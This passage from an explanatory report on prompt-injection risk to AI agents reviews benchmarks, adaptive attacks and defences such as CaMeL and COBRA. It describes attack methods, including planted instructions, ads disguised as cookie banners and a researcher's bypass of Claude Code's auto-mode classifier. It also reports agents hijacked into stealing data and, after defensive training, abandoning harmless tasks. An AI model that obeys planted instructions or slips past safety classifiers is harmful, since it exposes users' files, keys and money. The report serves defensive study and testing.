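Attackers can also wait for agents to install a malicious package by mistake. Many software companies publish setup instructions for AI agents, and some of these name packages that no longer exist. Anyone can then register those names. The research firm Pandex found 237 references to missing, mistyped or outdated packages in 8,565 such files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. Pandex registered harmless packages of its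 own, and the first agent ran one within four minutes. Agents at Fortune 500 companies later did the same. Pandex also found one case where somebody had already used the method with real malware, though the report identifies no victim.

### Which flaws attackers have exploited

The CVE catalogue usually includes conventional software flaws but often omits poisoned packages and injections. Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for attacks, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in products from 50 AI vendors. It concludes that only 4.2 per cent of AI-related CVEs show evidence of exploitation, and that headlines have exaggerated the danger. This conclusion is more credible because security companies usually have more to gain from alarm, but it also advertises Expel's skill at picking out the few flaws worth fixing first.

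The 4.2 per cent figure could be too low or too high. It covers 33 CVEs out of roughly 770 in ten tools, and leaves out the other 40 vendors. Nine of the ten tools have exactly three CVEs with evidence of exploitation, the same number that Expel chose to describe for each. The 33 therefore look like a selection of the most prominent cases, and a full count could be higher. But Expel accepts a published proof of concept or a high predicted risk as evidence, so some of the 33 may never have been used in a real attack.

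Expel's risk scores are more useful for comparing products. They estimate the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. The highest score for Langflow, a tool for building agents, is 100 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude tools it is about 30 per cent, and for OpenClaw 8 per cent, the lowest of the ten. OpenClaw has the longest public list of advisories, but attackers seem least likely to exploit its flaws. Expel says there was more activity against it earlier in the year, however.

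The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies a stricter test, listing a flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities only if there is evidence that attackers have used it. Expel found 11 AI-related entries up to 19 August 2026, ten of them added that year. Six are in Langflow and two are in LiteLLM, which connects applications to different companies' models. The other three are in Ray and MLflow, which developers use to build and run machine-learning systems, and Trivy, a security scanner. None is in a browser, desktop or coding agent.

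The Langflow flaws are familiar software flaws: the program ran code or workflows without properly checking who made the request or what that person had permission to run. An attacker can search the internet for servers running Langflow and attack each one in the same way, without having to manipulate a model.

Absence from CISA's catalogue is weaker evidence of no exploitation for injections than for flaws like these, because the catalogue accepts only flaws that have a CVE. The vendors involved in Comment and Control never requested one. Even if a criminal used a similar method to steal a company's keys, the catalogue could not list it without a CVE.

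### Why there are so few known victims

Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported at most a handful of documented victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells protection against such attacks, so it has no reason to understate the number. But researchers have broken into almost every well-known agent they have tested.

Criminals have easier ways to make money than hijacking agents. Suppose a malicious page gets 100,000 visits a month. If agents make 1 per cent of those visits and 1 per cent of the agents obey the page, the attacker hijacks ten agents, some of which won't have access to anything valuable. If one human visitor in 1,000 falls for a fake download, the same page infects 99 people. These figures are invented, but Google gives a similar explanation. It says attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that injection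 used to be difficult and hijacked AI systems often failed to carry out the malicious action.

Criminals' use of AI fits this explanation. Help Net Security reports that thieves have broken into companies' cloud accounts to use and resell the companies' access to language models, sometimes running up more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day. The North Korea-linked group also had a working coding agent it could attack, but it still began by using fake recruiters.

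Limited deployment matters too, and it helps explain which agents criminals have targeted. Most of the cases above involve coding agents, which are common, hold valuable keys and run on machines where developers install strangers' software every day. Browser agents that can act in logged-in accounts are newer, and vendors have kept changing them. An attacker who had perfected a method against Atlas would have lost that target in August 2026. But this explanation is getting weaker as companies add agents to browsers that millions of people already use.

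Some attacks must also have gone unnoticed, since a hijacked agent's actions look like the user's own and may leave no trace on the employer's systems, as in ShadowLeak. Vendors hold the best records but rarely report whether they have searched them for attacks. Poor detection explains the lack of known spying cases better than the lack of known fraud cases, because a company may never learn that someone copied its email, but people notice when money leaves their accounts. Widespread theft through agents would probably have produced complaints by now.

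Coordinated disclosure has also prevented some attacks. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak before anyone outside Microsoft and the company that reported it knew how it worked, so criminals had no chance to copy it. Disclosure protects users less when the vendor fixes only one attack route or declines to fix anything, as happened with several browser agents.

The remaining possibility is that criminals are adopting the technique slowly. Researchers published working methods for stealing data in 2025, and Google still found no significant use of them on the web in early 2026. By summer, sellers were advertising injection tools and websites contained attempts to redirect payments. This sequence fits slow adoption, but it would look much the same if security companies had simply begun to search harder. Criminals seem to have held back so far mainly because they have easier options, since they have readily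 attacked AI tools through ordinary flaws and poisoned packages. They would have more reason to use injection if defenders closed those routes, or if agents with access to people's bank accounts became as common as email programs.

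## How do researchers measure whether an agent can be hijacked?

Researchers usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. If an agent obeys 12 of 600 planted instructions, the rate is 2 per cent. The rate depends on the attacks as much as on the agent, since the same agent may resist a clumsy planted instruction every time but obey a well-made one half the time.

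### Why a low rate can still be dangerous

Attackers can often repeat an attack cheaply, so what matters to them is the chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and more than 99.9 per cent after 1,000. The formula applies both to 100 emails sent to one person's agent and to one web page that 100 people's agents read. With the web page, the attacker can't choose whose agent is hijacked, but that may not matter if the goal is theft.

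In practice, attempts are seldom independent. An average success rate of 1 per cent could mean that each of 100 attacks works once in 100 tries, or that one always works and the other 99 never do. In the first case, repeating any one attack 100 times gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In the second, repeating an attack chosen at random gives only a 1 per cent chance, but trying each attack once guarantees success.

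### How a test is built

A test needs a legitimate task for the agent, content an attacker could plausibly have planted, a goal for the attacker, and a way to decide whether the agent carried out that goal.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on requests to look something up online and then act on it. It pairs nine legitimate tasks, such as installing a software package by following advice on a forum, with 24 attacker goals, such as stealing the user's files, altering them or disrupting the machine. Each pairing has four versions, because the user's request can be vague or detailed and the attacker's planted instruction can be in ordinary language or code, which makes 864 cases in total. The agent works on a virtual desktop connected to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, so a successful attack harms nobody. The attacker can write only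 where these sites normally let people write, but the researchers assume the attacker has guessed what the user will ask for.

In the main version of the test, the agent starts on the page that contains the planted text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out the attacker's goal in 42.9 per cent of cases and OpenAI's Operator in 7.6 per cent, the lowest rate of any computer-use agent tested. Their makers have since replaced these early products. Liao and colleagues also tested newer models in a more realistic setting, where the agent had to find the page itself. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in 83 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 50 per cent.

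The starting point of a test matters because an agent can escape an attack through incompetence. To be hijacked, it has to reach the planted text, decide to follow it, and then do what it asks. Early agents often failed at the last step. They tried to pursue the attacker's goal in up to 92.5 per cent of cases, but the highest success rate was 66.2 per cent. A more capable model could therefore have a higher attack success rate without being more likely to follow planted instructions.

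*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks that put instructions on an agent's screen. The researchers built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and planted the instructions in pop-up advertisements, chat messages and emails. About 72 per cent of the 306 test cases needed access to the user's computer, and the rest needed only a browser. The researchers tested eight agents. On certain sites, the attacks succeeded up to 51 per cent of the time against computer-use agents with full system access, and up to 100 per cent of the time against agents confined to a browser.

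Those are the worst results on individual sites, so they overstate the average risk. Some sites also had few cases, and Messenger had only about 23. In general, agents were more likely to adopt a planted instruction if it was closely related to the user's task. Zenity exploited this tendency when it presented its attack on Comet as part of accepting a meeting.

### What counts as success

Liao and colleagues score their test with a program that checks what happened, for example whether a file is gone. Cao and colleagues give a record of the agent's actions to three language models and accept the majority verdict. A program is harder to fool but can check only for outcomes that its author anticipated.

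The choice of scorer can noticeably change the result. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents, with 40 tasks and 56 kinds of attack, and scored the runs with both a language model and automatic checks. The average attack success rate was 19.6 per cent by the language model's scoring and 15.4 per cent by the automatic checks. The language model counted a run as a hijack if the planted text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, while the checks looked for specific traces, such as a changed file or a request to the attacker's server. By the language model's scoring, the success rates for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent, though some of the 19 models were very old.

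Researchers also have to record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. Some count an attack as successful only if the agent also completes that task, since a user is less likely to notice a hijack when the work gets done. This rule makes the reported attack success rate lower than counting every harmful action would.

### Attacks that adapt

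Many tests use a fixed attack, which researchers write in advance and never change. The title of a 2025 paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, sums up the problem with these tests. A vendor has to release a defence before knowing which attacks it will face, and attackers can then study the defence and design a way past it. An agent that resists a fixed attack may therefore still be hijacked by an adaptive one, which the attacker revises in response to the agent's behaviour.

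Public red-teaming competitions invite people to attack AI systems and rely on them to adapt their attacks. Dziemian and colleagues reported in 2026 on a competition in which attacks succeeded against all 13 models across 41 scenarios. Nguyen and colleagues note that the models included leading systems with their defences switched on, and that entrants made more than 8,000 successful attacks. That total would grow with the number of entrants, so it is evidence that every model could be hijacked, but it doesn't measure how easily.

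Two studies automated the attack process. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one language model write the attacks, analyze each failure and store the lesson for later attacks. They tested this on 50 of RedTeamCUA's forum cases, with up to 10 attempts at each. In *Conartist*, Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put false but plausible claims in what the agent reads and revised them according to how it reacted. They ran 576 cases on OpenClaw, with up to three attempts at each.

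| Model attacked | Method | Cases | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SIR | 50 | 16% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SIR | 50 | 4% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | SIR | 50 | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Conartist | 576 | 3.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Conartist | 576 | 5.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Conartist | 576 | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Conartist | 576 | 2.1% | 17.2% |

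In every row, the adaptive attack succeeded at least three times as often as the fixed one. Gemini 3.5 Flash would have seemed immune if tested with the fixed attack alone. Rong and colleagues also tried an even simpler attack, a single blunt instruction, which failed in all 576 cases against all four of their models.

Some of the difference comes from repetition, because the adaptive methods had several attempts at each case, while a fixed attack has nothing to revise. Xiong and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of learning by running their method with learning switched off but still allowing 10 attempts. The attack success rates were 34 per cent for Opus 4.6, 10 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 8 per cent for Gemini. Learning from failure therefore added between 14 and 20 percentage points.

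Their attacker had better information than most real ones because, after each failure, it could see the agent's screen, its actions and any reasoning the model returned. An outsider can't see these on a victim's machine but can practise elsewhere, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation. To test whether practice would help, the researchers froze the lessons their attacker had learned and applied them to 50 new cases built around an unfamiliar task. The lessons raised the success rate from 28 to 48 per cent on Opus 4.6, from 12 to 20 per cent on Opus 4.8 and from 6 to 26 per cent on Gemini.

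Rehearsal worked much less well for Conartist. When the attacker didn't know what the user would ask for and got no feedback from the victim's agent, the success rate dropped to about 3 per cent. The higher rates in the table therefore apply to an attacker who knows the task and can watch the agent respond.

Conartist's results also test the repetition formula. Against Qwen3.5-Plus, it succeeded in 15.6 per cent of cases on the first attempt, 22.4 per cent within two and 32.1 per cent within three. If the attempts had been independent and every case equally hard, the formula would give about 29 per cent within two attempts and 40 per cent within three. The real figures are lower, even though the attacker was learning, because the easy cases succeed first and leave the harder ones for later attempts. For repeated attacks on the same target, the formula therefore tends to give an upper estimate.

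Rong and colleagues report what their attacks cost, which is unusual. The average was 8 to 12 cents per case on OpenClaw. In a separate test on 24 RedTeamCUA cases, where the agent worked through a graphical desktop, the average ranged from $0.92 for Qwen3.5-Plus to $4.42 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Dividing by the success rates gives about $1.40 per successful hijack for the Qwen agent and about $27 for the Claude agent. These figures exclude the researchers' time.

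### Are newer models harder to hijack?

The clearest evidence of progress comes from studies that attacked successive models in the same way. The percentages below are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| RedTeamCUA, agent finds the page itself | Claude Opus 4.5: 83% | Claude Opus 4.6: 50% |
| SIR's cases, fixed attack | Claude Opus 4.6: 16% | Claude Opus 4.8: 4% |
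| SIR's cases, adaptive attack | Claude Opus 4.6: 54% | Claude Opus 4.8: 24% |

The rate fell each time, and under adaptive attack it more than halved between models that Anthropic released about three months apart. With only 50 cases, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 40 to 67 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 14 to 37 per cent for Opus 4.8, but they don't overlap, so the fall is probably real. The fall is also more impressive than it looks, because a more capable model is better able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

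The rates in different rows aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 scored 50 per cent in one study and 16 per cent in another, although both used RedTeamCUA's environment and fixed attacks. The researchers chose different cases, and their attack texts and software may also have differed. Such a large gap for the same model is a good reason to distrust any comparison between vendors' published rates.

In a more recent study by Rong and colleagues, the attack succeeded in 16 of 24 desktop cases against Qwen3.5-Plus and in four of 24 against Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rate for Claude was 16.7 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 7 to 36 per cent. Anthropic's screenshot scanning, which can halt a task, probably lowered that rate. But the agent finished only 41.7 per cent of the users' tasks, and none when the attacks were crude enough to trigger the scan every time.

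Developers publish their own test results, often in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers prompt-injection resistance and the misuse of coding and computer-use agents. In August 2026, Anthropic also compared its latest models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a post announcing a change to its coding agent. With extra safeguards switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average against Anthropic's models and 19.03 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

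Anthropic's figure of 0.09 per cent is more than 250 times lower than the 24 per cent that Xiong and colleagues measured for Opus 4.8, released a few months before. Better training may explain some of the difference. But Anthropic's figure comes from attacks that nobody revised against the models being tested, whereas SIR kept trying new approaches until one worked or it ran out of attempts. Later that month, people publicly disputed which of these methods resembles a real attacker.

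### The Auto Mode dispute

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, allows or blocks most of the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on 7 August that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August. To support the change, Anthropic cited a test it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs.

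Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside the test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the equivalent mode of OpenAI's Codex, succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time.

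Anthropic disclosed several limits of the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so that every model in the test would face them for the first time. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both agents, which left out the safeguards built into the companies' browser extensions. After the test, OpenAI released a new version of its approval mode, which might have changed its result.

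The next day, Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation. He suggested an attack using a malicious software package and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop it.

Rehberger published a working attack on 26 August. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* summarises Rehberger's results against Opus 5 in auto mode. The main attack ran the attacker's code in three of five runs. A second version succeeded in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in another. Rehberger warned that these samples are too small to give a general success rate. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, mentions a claimed success rate of 80 per cent, which matches the best of the three sets. Across all three sets, the attacks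 succeeded in ten of 15 runs, or 67 per cent.

In a few runs, Claude detected a problem and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked the command. A test that records only whether the attack succeeded would miss this kind of failure.

In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code*, another researcher, veganmosfet, got Opus 5 in auto mode to run code from an untrusted server in six of ten runs of the same scenario. The classifier blocked the code in the other four. Even so, veganmosfet called the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode the hardest prompt-injection challenge they had seen.

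The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a separate attack that ran code through Claude Code in auto mode and through Codex in its equivalent mode. The attack worked when someone used the agent to check another party's software for security flaws. The affected models included Claude Sonnet 5, which had a perfect score in the commissioned test.

According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report, saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and that users should rely on isolation and network limits for security. Rehberger thought this was hard to reconcile with publicity about a rate of 0.00 per cent. Crosley defends Anthropic's position but thinks the company should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment from the technology news site The Register, according to The Next Web's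 *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

### What each sample can support

The commissioned test ran each of its 72 scenarios ten times, for 720 runs in total. The number of scenarios limits what the test can show about new attacks, because all ten runs of a scenario use the same task, tools and planted text. If the model recognises the text as hostile in one run, it will probably do so in all ten, so the other nine add little information.

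If a share q of all scenarios like these would work against Claude, the chance that 72 chosen at random include none that work is (1 − q)^72, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 4 per cent. So by the usual statistical standard, the test is consistent with anything from no working scenarios to about one in 25. Treating the 720 runs as independent would lower that limit to about 0.4 per cent, making the evidence look ten times stronger than it is. Testing three Claude models on the same 72 scenarios doesn't lower the limit, because it adds no new scenarios.

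An attack that worked at least 26 per cent of the time would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in a scenario's ten runs. The test could easily have missed an attack that worked 5 per cent of the time, which would have had a 60 per cent chance of failing in all ten.

The 5.83 per cent rate for GPT-5.6 Sol also needs careful interpretation. It represents 42 successful attacks in 720 runs, which could have come from five scenarios that nearly always worked or from 42 that each worked once. The five reliable scenarios would be much more useful to an attacker.

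Rehberger and veganmosfet have the opposite problem, with several runs but almost no variety. The table uses exact 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Test of auto mode | Successes | Distinct scenarios | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 0 of 720 | 72 | At most about 4% of similar scenarios work |
| Rehberger's main attack | 3 of 5 | 1 | This attack works 15 to 95% of the time |
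| Rehberger's second version | 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 | 1, in two configurations | It works 15 to 95% or 28 to 99% of the time |
| veganmosfet's attack | 6 of 10 | 1 | This attack works 26 to 88% of the time |

The independent researchers' figures are success rates for particular attacks, published because those attacks worked, so they don't show what share of all attacks would succeed. But an attacker needs only one reliable method, and even the lowest of these estimates, 15 per cent, would be a serious risk for anyone who encountered the attack.

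The results are compatible because they describe different sets of attacks. Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios, and it was of a different kind, as Willison acknowledged on 30 August after a reader pointed it out. The attacker had arranged Claude's surroundings so that a series of reasonable steps would cause harm, and Claude took those steps without following any hostile instruction. Tests that use planted instructions, however many, cannot measure how often this kind of attack works.

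Without auto mode, attacks on Claude succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time on average, which would fit two successes in 2,160 runs if the figure covers the same three models and scenarios. This helps explain the zero with auto mode on, because the models already resisted nearly every attack and left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The test is good evidence that the newer models resist attacks tuned against Opus 4.7, but very weak evidence about auto mode itself.

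In other tests that Anthropic reported in the same post, the classifier failed to block 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in one experiment and 7 per cent of the artificial attacks in another. Those misses matter little if the model almost never proposes a harmful action. In veganmosfet's scenario, however, the model tried to run the code every time, so the classifier was the only safeguard, and it allowed the code through in six runs out of ten.

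An agent can pass a security test even when a reliable attack against it exists. Suppose that 2 per cent of all possible attack ideas work against an agent. A test of 72 ideas chosen at random would find none that work 23 per cent of the time. An attacker who tried 100 ideas would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and could then use it on every user. To measure this risk, a tester would have to let attackers revise their methods against the current product.

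Anthropic tightened auto mode's rules in early September but didn't say in its release notes whether the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Its published test results cover only Claude Code.

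## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Training, filters and requests for confirmation make an attack less likely to succeed, but a persistent attacker may still get through. Restricting what the agent can access limits the damage if that happens. A few experimental designs make whole classes of attack impossible, but agents built this way finish fewer tasks.

### Training models to ignore injections

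Developers harden an agent by attacking it themselves. An automated tool, usually another language model, writes prompt injections and tries them on the agent in a simulated environment. The developer keeps the ones that work and retrains the agent to finish the user's task without following them.

More successful attacks ought to make better training material. Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH tested this in *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). They ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models on 560 simulated tasks. They then retrained each model on each tool's successful attacks, either by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, or by having it imitate recorded correct actions. Finally, they tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. The table gives each agent's worst result of the three.

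| Model and training method | Training attacks (RL-Hammer, PISmith) | Hijacked after RL-Hammer training | Hijacked after PISmith training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 4,282 and 7,132 | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 4,282 and 7,132 | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 1,671 and 1,783 | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 1,671 and 1,783 | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

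PISmith always supplied more attacks, and agents trained on them were easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. Both agents in each comparison had been trained, so the result doesn't show that trained agents were easier to hijack than untrained ones. The evidence is also weaker than that count suggests. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7 per cent larger, and the gaps were one and two tasks. The Qwen collections differed much more in size, but training on the larger one led to eight more hijacked tasks with one method and one fewer with the other. The hijacking rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026).

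He and colleagues think the attack tools get stuck on one trick because, once a tool finds one that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool could satisfy its variety feature by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such variations may learn to resist one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

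A defence system called PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives its attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Against two small models trained this way, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average, Help Net Security reports. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to four of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Those attackers ran on a 4-billion-parameter model, so an attacker using a stronger model might succeed more often.

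Training can also make an agent less useful, because it may learn to give up whenever a document contains anything that sounds like an order. Llama completed 40.2 per cent of 97 harmless tasks before training. After reinforcement learning it completed 26 to 30 per cent, and after imitation only about 16 per cent. With PIPETTE, Qwen completed slightly more tasks than before.

Training a model to resist injection can also make some failures more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of LLaMA-3.3-70B trained this way, on the email assistant that had permission only to read. Ordinary LLaMA wrongly sent a reply in about half of cases, and SecAlign in more than 85 per cent. The researchers suggest that SecAlign was trained on typical injection phrases, which these polite business emails didn't contain. Neither model sent anything in response to 4,300 injections written by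 people. But when asked to report suspicious content, LLaMA flagged 89.8 per cent and SecAlign 54.6 per cent.

Leading commercial models resist attacks better. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) ran ten attacks they considered hard through Anthropic's computer-use service, with its classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to resist two, both times sending a sales report to someone whose email address resembled a colleague's. With only ten attacks, Opus 5's result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent.

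### Filters and confirmation

A classifier that scans incoming content can miss an attack or discard something the agent needs. PromptGuard, a widely tested filter from Meta, removes any email or document it flags. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than another defence, PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16.2 per cent of users' tasks with PromptGuard, compared with 58.1 per cent with PIPETTE.

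Filters also struggle with text that doesn't look like an attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of PromptGuard on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. They measured how often each version rated a randomly chosen email with the claim as more suspicious than one without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the two versions scored 43 and 59. The test was deliberately hard, because the emails alone don't show whether the user really gave permission. To check that, a filter would need the user's instructions as well as the incoming mail.

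Asking the user to confirm an action brings in someone who knows whether they want it. But people who see many requests start approving them without reading, which security researchers call confirmation fatigue. Attackers can also bypass the request or forge the user's reply, as they did with Atlas and Claude Desktop. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the user with a classifier, which brings back the risk that the classifier is wrong.

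Telling an assistant in advance what needs approval helps. In each of 100 scenarios, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an assistant an email thread containing a task it was allowed to do and a message to an outsider that it was not allowed to send. No attacker was involved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six. When the user had added that outside messages needed sign-off, the numbers fell to 12, zero and zero. These models are no longer the newest, but the precaution takes only one sentence to write.

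### Limiting the damage

Isolation means running the agent on a separate machine or in a container, away from the user's files. It kept the attack on Meta's Muse from spreading beyond one user's cloud computer, but that computer held the conversations and credentials an attacker would want. Isolation protects whatever the user keeps out of the isolated environment, but an agent without access to anything valuable can do little useful work.

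Limits on outgoing connections stop a hijacked agent from contacting the attacker. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tested this with an agent they had told to obey any instruction on its screen, so that the model would not refuse the attacks. They ran 21 attacks that needed a connection to an unapproved site. All 21 succeeded without the limits and none succeeded with them. The agent could still carry out the corresponding legitimate operations with the limits in place.

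In another set of tests, the same limit blocked all five attacks that used a different site, but none of the 14 that misused the approved site the agent was already on. For example, a user might ask the agent to comment on a GitLab project, and an injection might make it add an access key to another project there. Blocking those 14 attacks required a list of approved operations for each site. Such a list covers only web traffic, and an email program can send messages by another route. An approved service can also pass data on to an attacker, as Microsoft's did in EchoLeak.

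A separate account with few permissions limits what a hijacked agent can do on sites the user has to leave open. It also lets a company distinguish the agent's actions from its owner's. However, the security vendor Nudge Security, cited in Help Net Security's *Week in review*, says agents that employees build inside work software often run with the credentials and access of whoever created them. A separate account helps less with a personal inbox, which the agent has to use.

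Fixed prohibitions, such as Comet's block on local file addresses, barely reduce an agent's usefulness when no legitimate task needs the forbidden action. They fail when there is another way to get the same result, as when a shopping assistant placed Atlas's order on Amazon.

### Planning before reading

All these restrictions are designed for agents in which a hostile page can reach the model that decides what to do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps such pages away from that model. It builds on Willison's 2023 idea of using one model to plan and another to read. If a user asks the agent to email the total of the latest invoice to the accountant, one model plans the steps and the other reads the invoice to find the total.

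1. The planner, a model that sees only the user's request, writes a short program. It says to find the latest invoice, extract the total, look up the accountant's address and send the total there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the value.
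4. The interpreter records that the value came from an untrusted document. Before a consequential action such as sending an email, it checks that the security rules allow the action to use values from that source.

An instruction in the invoice to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the model that reads the invoice can't send email and the program has no line for forwarding the inbox. The planner never sees the invoice, so the instruction can't change the plan.

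The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means that only actions in the plan can run, but the values those actions use can still be false. If the invoice contains a false total, the agent will send it to the accountant. CaMeL's rules can block some dangerous uses of untrusted values, but only if the software can determine what each action does.

### Why a changing screen makes this difficult

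When an agent sends email through a dedicated tool, the software can read the recipient, the subject and the text. A click gives it only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might close a window, delete a file or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen before every action. A CaMeL planner isn't allowed to, because the screen may contain an attacker's text. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) proposed that the planner instead write a program before the agent starts, with many branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner covering the page or a browser that is already open. While the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, a second check compares the description with the condition the planner wrote, and the interpreter chooses the matching branch.

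For computer use, these plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with about 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's programs on ordinary text-based tasks. About half of each computer-use plan never ran. Plans written without guidance on checking the screen succeeded on 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 35 for the full method.

The researchers say the design retains up to 57 per cent of the performance of a leading model. On 109 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use, the agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62 in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28 per cent, on the first. A user would need some way to recognise the successful attempt, and couldn't safely repeat a task such as making a payment. The unprotected agent used for comparison was also weaker than usual, because the researchers stopped it after 15 steps to save time and money.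 It scored 37.7 per cent on OSWorld, compared with its published score of 58.1 per cent with 50 steps.

The paper also reports that the design improved a small open model's score by 19 per cent, from 24.4 to 29.0 per cent, but the higher figure allows three attempts. With one attempt, the protected model scores about 22 per cent, slightly below the unprotected model. The increase in token use is more modest, at 1.88 times as many tokens. Performance depends mostly on the planner, since three very different screen-reading models scored within about three percentage points of each other. Stronger planners may therefore close some of the gap.

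### Branch steering

A plan that covers many situations gives an attacker many legitimate branches to choose from. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that make the quarantined model misread the screen, so that the interpreter takes a branch the attacker prefers. The attacker adds no instructions. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan allowed for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

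In tests, neither checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code nor asking an independent model for a second opinion was a reliable safeguard. Stricter checks caught more attacks but also blocked more legitimate actions. The attacker needed to predict roughly what the planner would write, which is easy for a routine step like a cookie banner but harder for a money transfer, where several misjudgements would have to coincide.

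Zingrillo and colleagues published a defence called COBRA in October 2026. The planner still writes a branching program in advance, but it also states which websites, operations and values each branch may use. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing web request and every MCP call against the current branch's limits. Suppose a branch for closing a cookie banner may contact only the shop the user named. An advertisement can still fool the model into clicking, but the software blocks the request to the attacker's site before it leaves the machine.

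The researchers built a benchmark with 199 attack cases, and COBRA blocked them all. On the 74 cases that other agents could attempt, attacks succeeded 94.4 per cent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 per cent against the earlier CaMeL design. COBRA's perfect score is weaker evidence of security because an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that moment. Harm within a limit that the planner had set too loosely might not have counted. Other people's benchmarks provide a better test. Of their 1,312 attacks, 1,259 were within COBRA's stated scope, and it blocked all of those.

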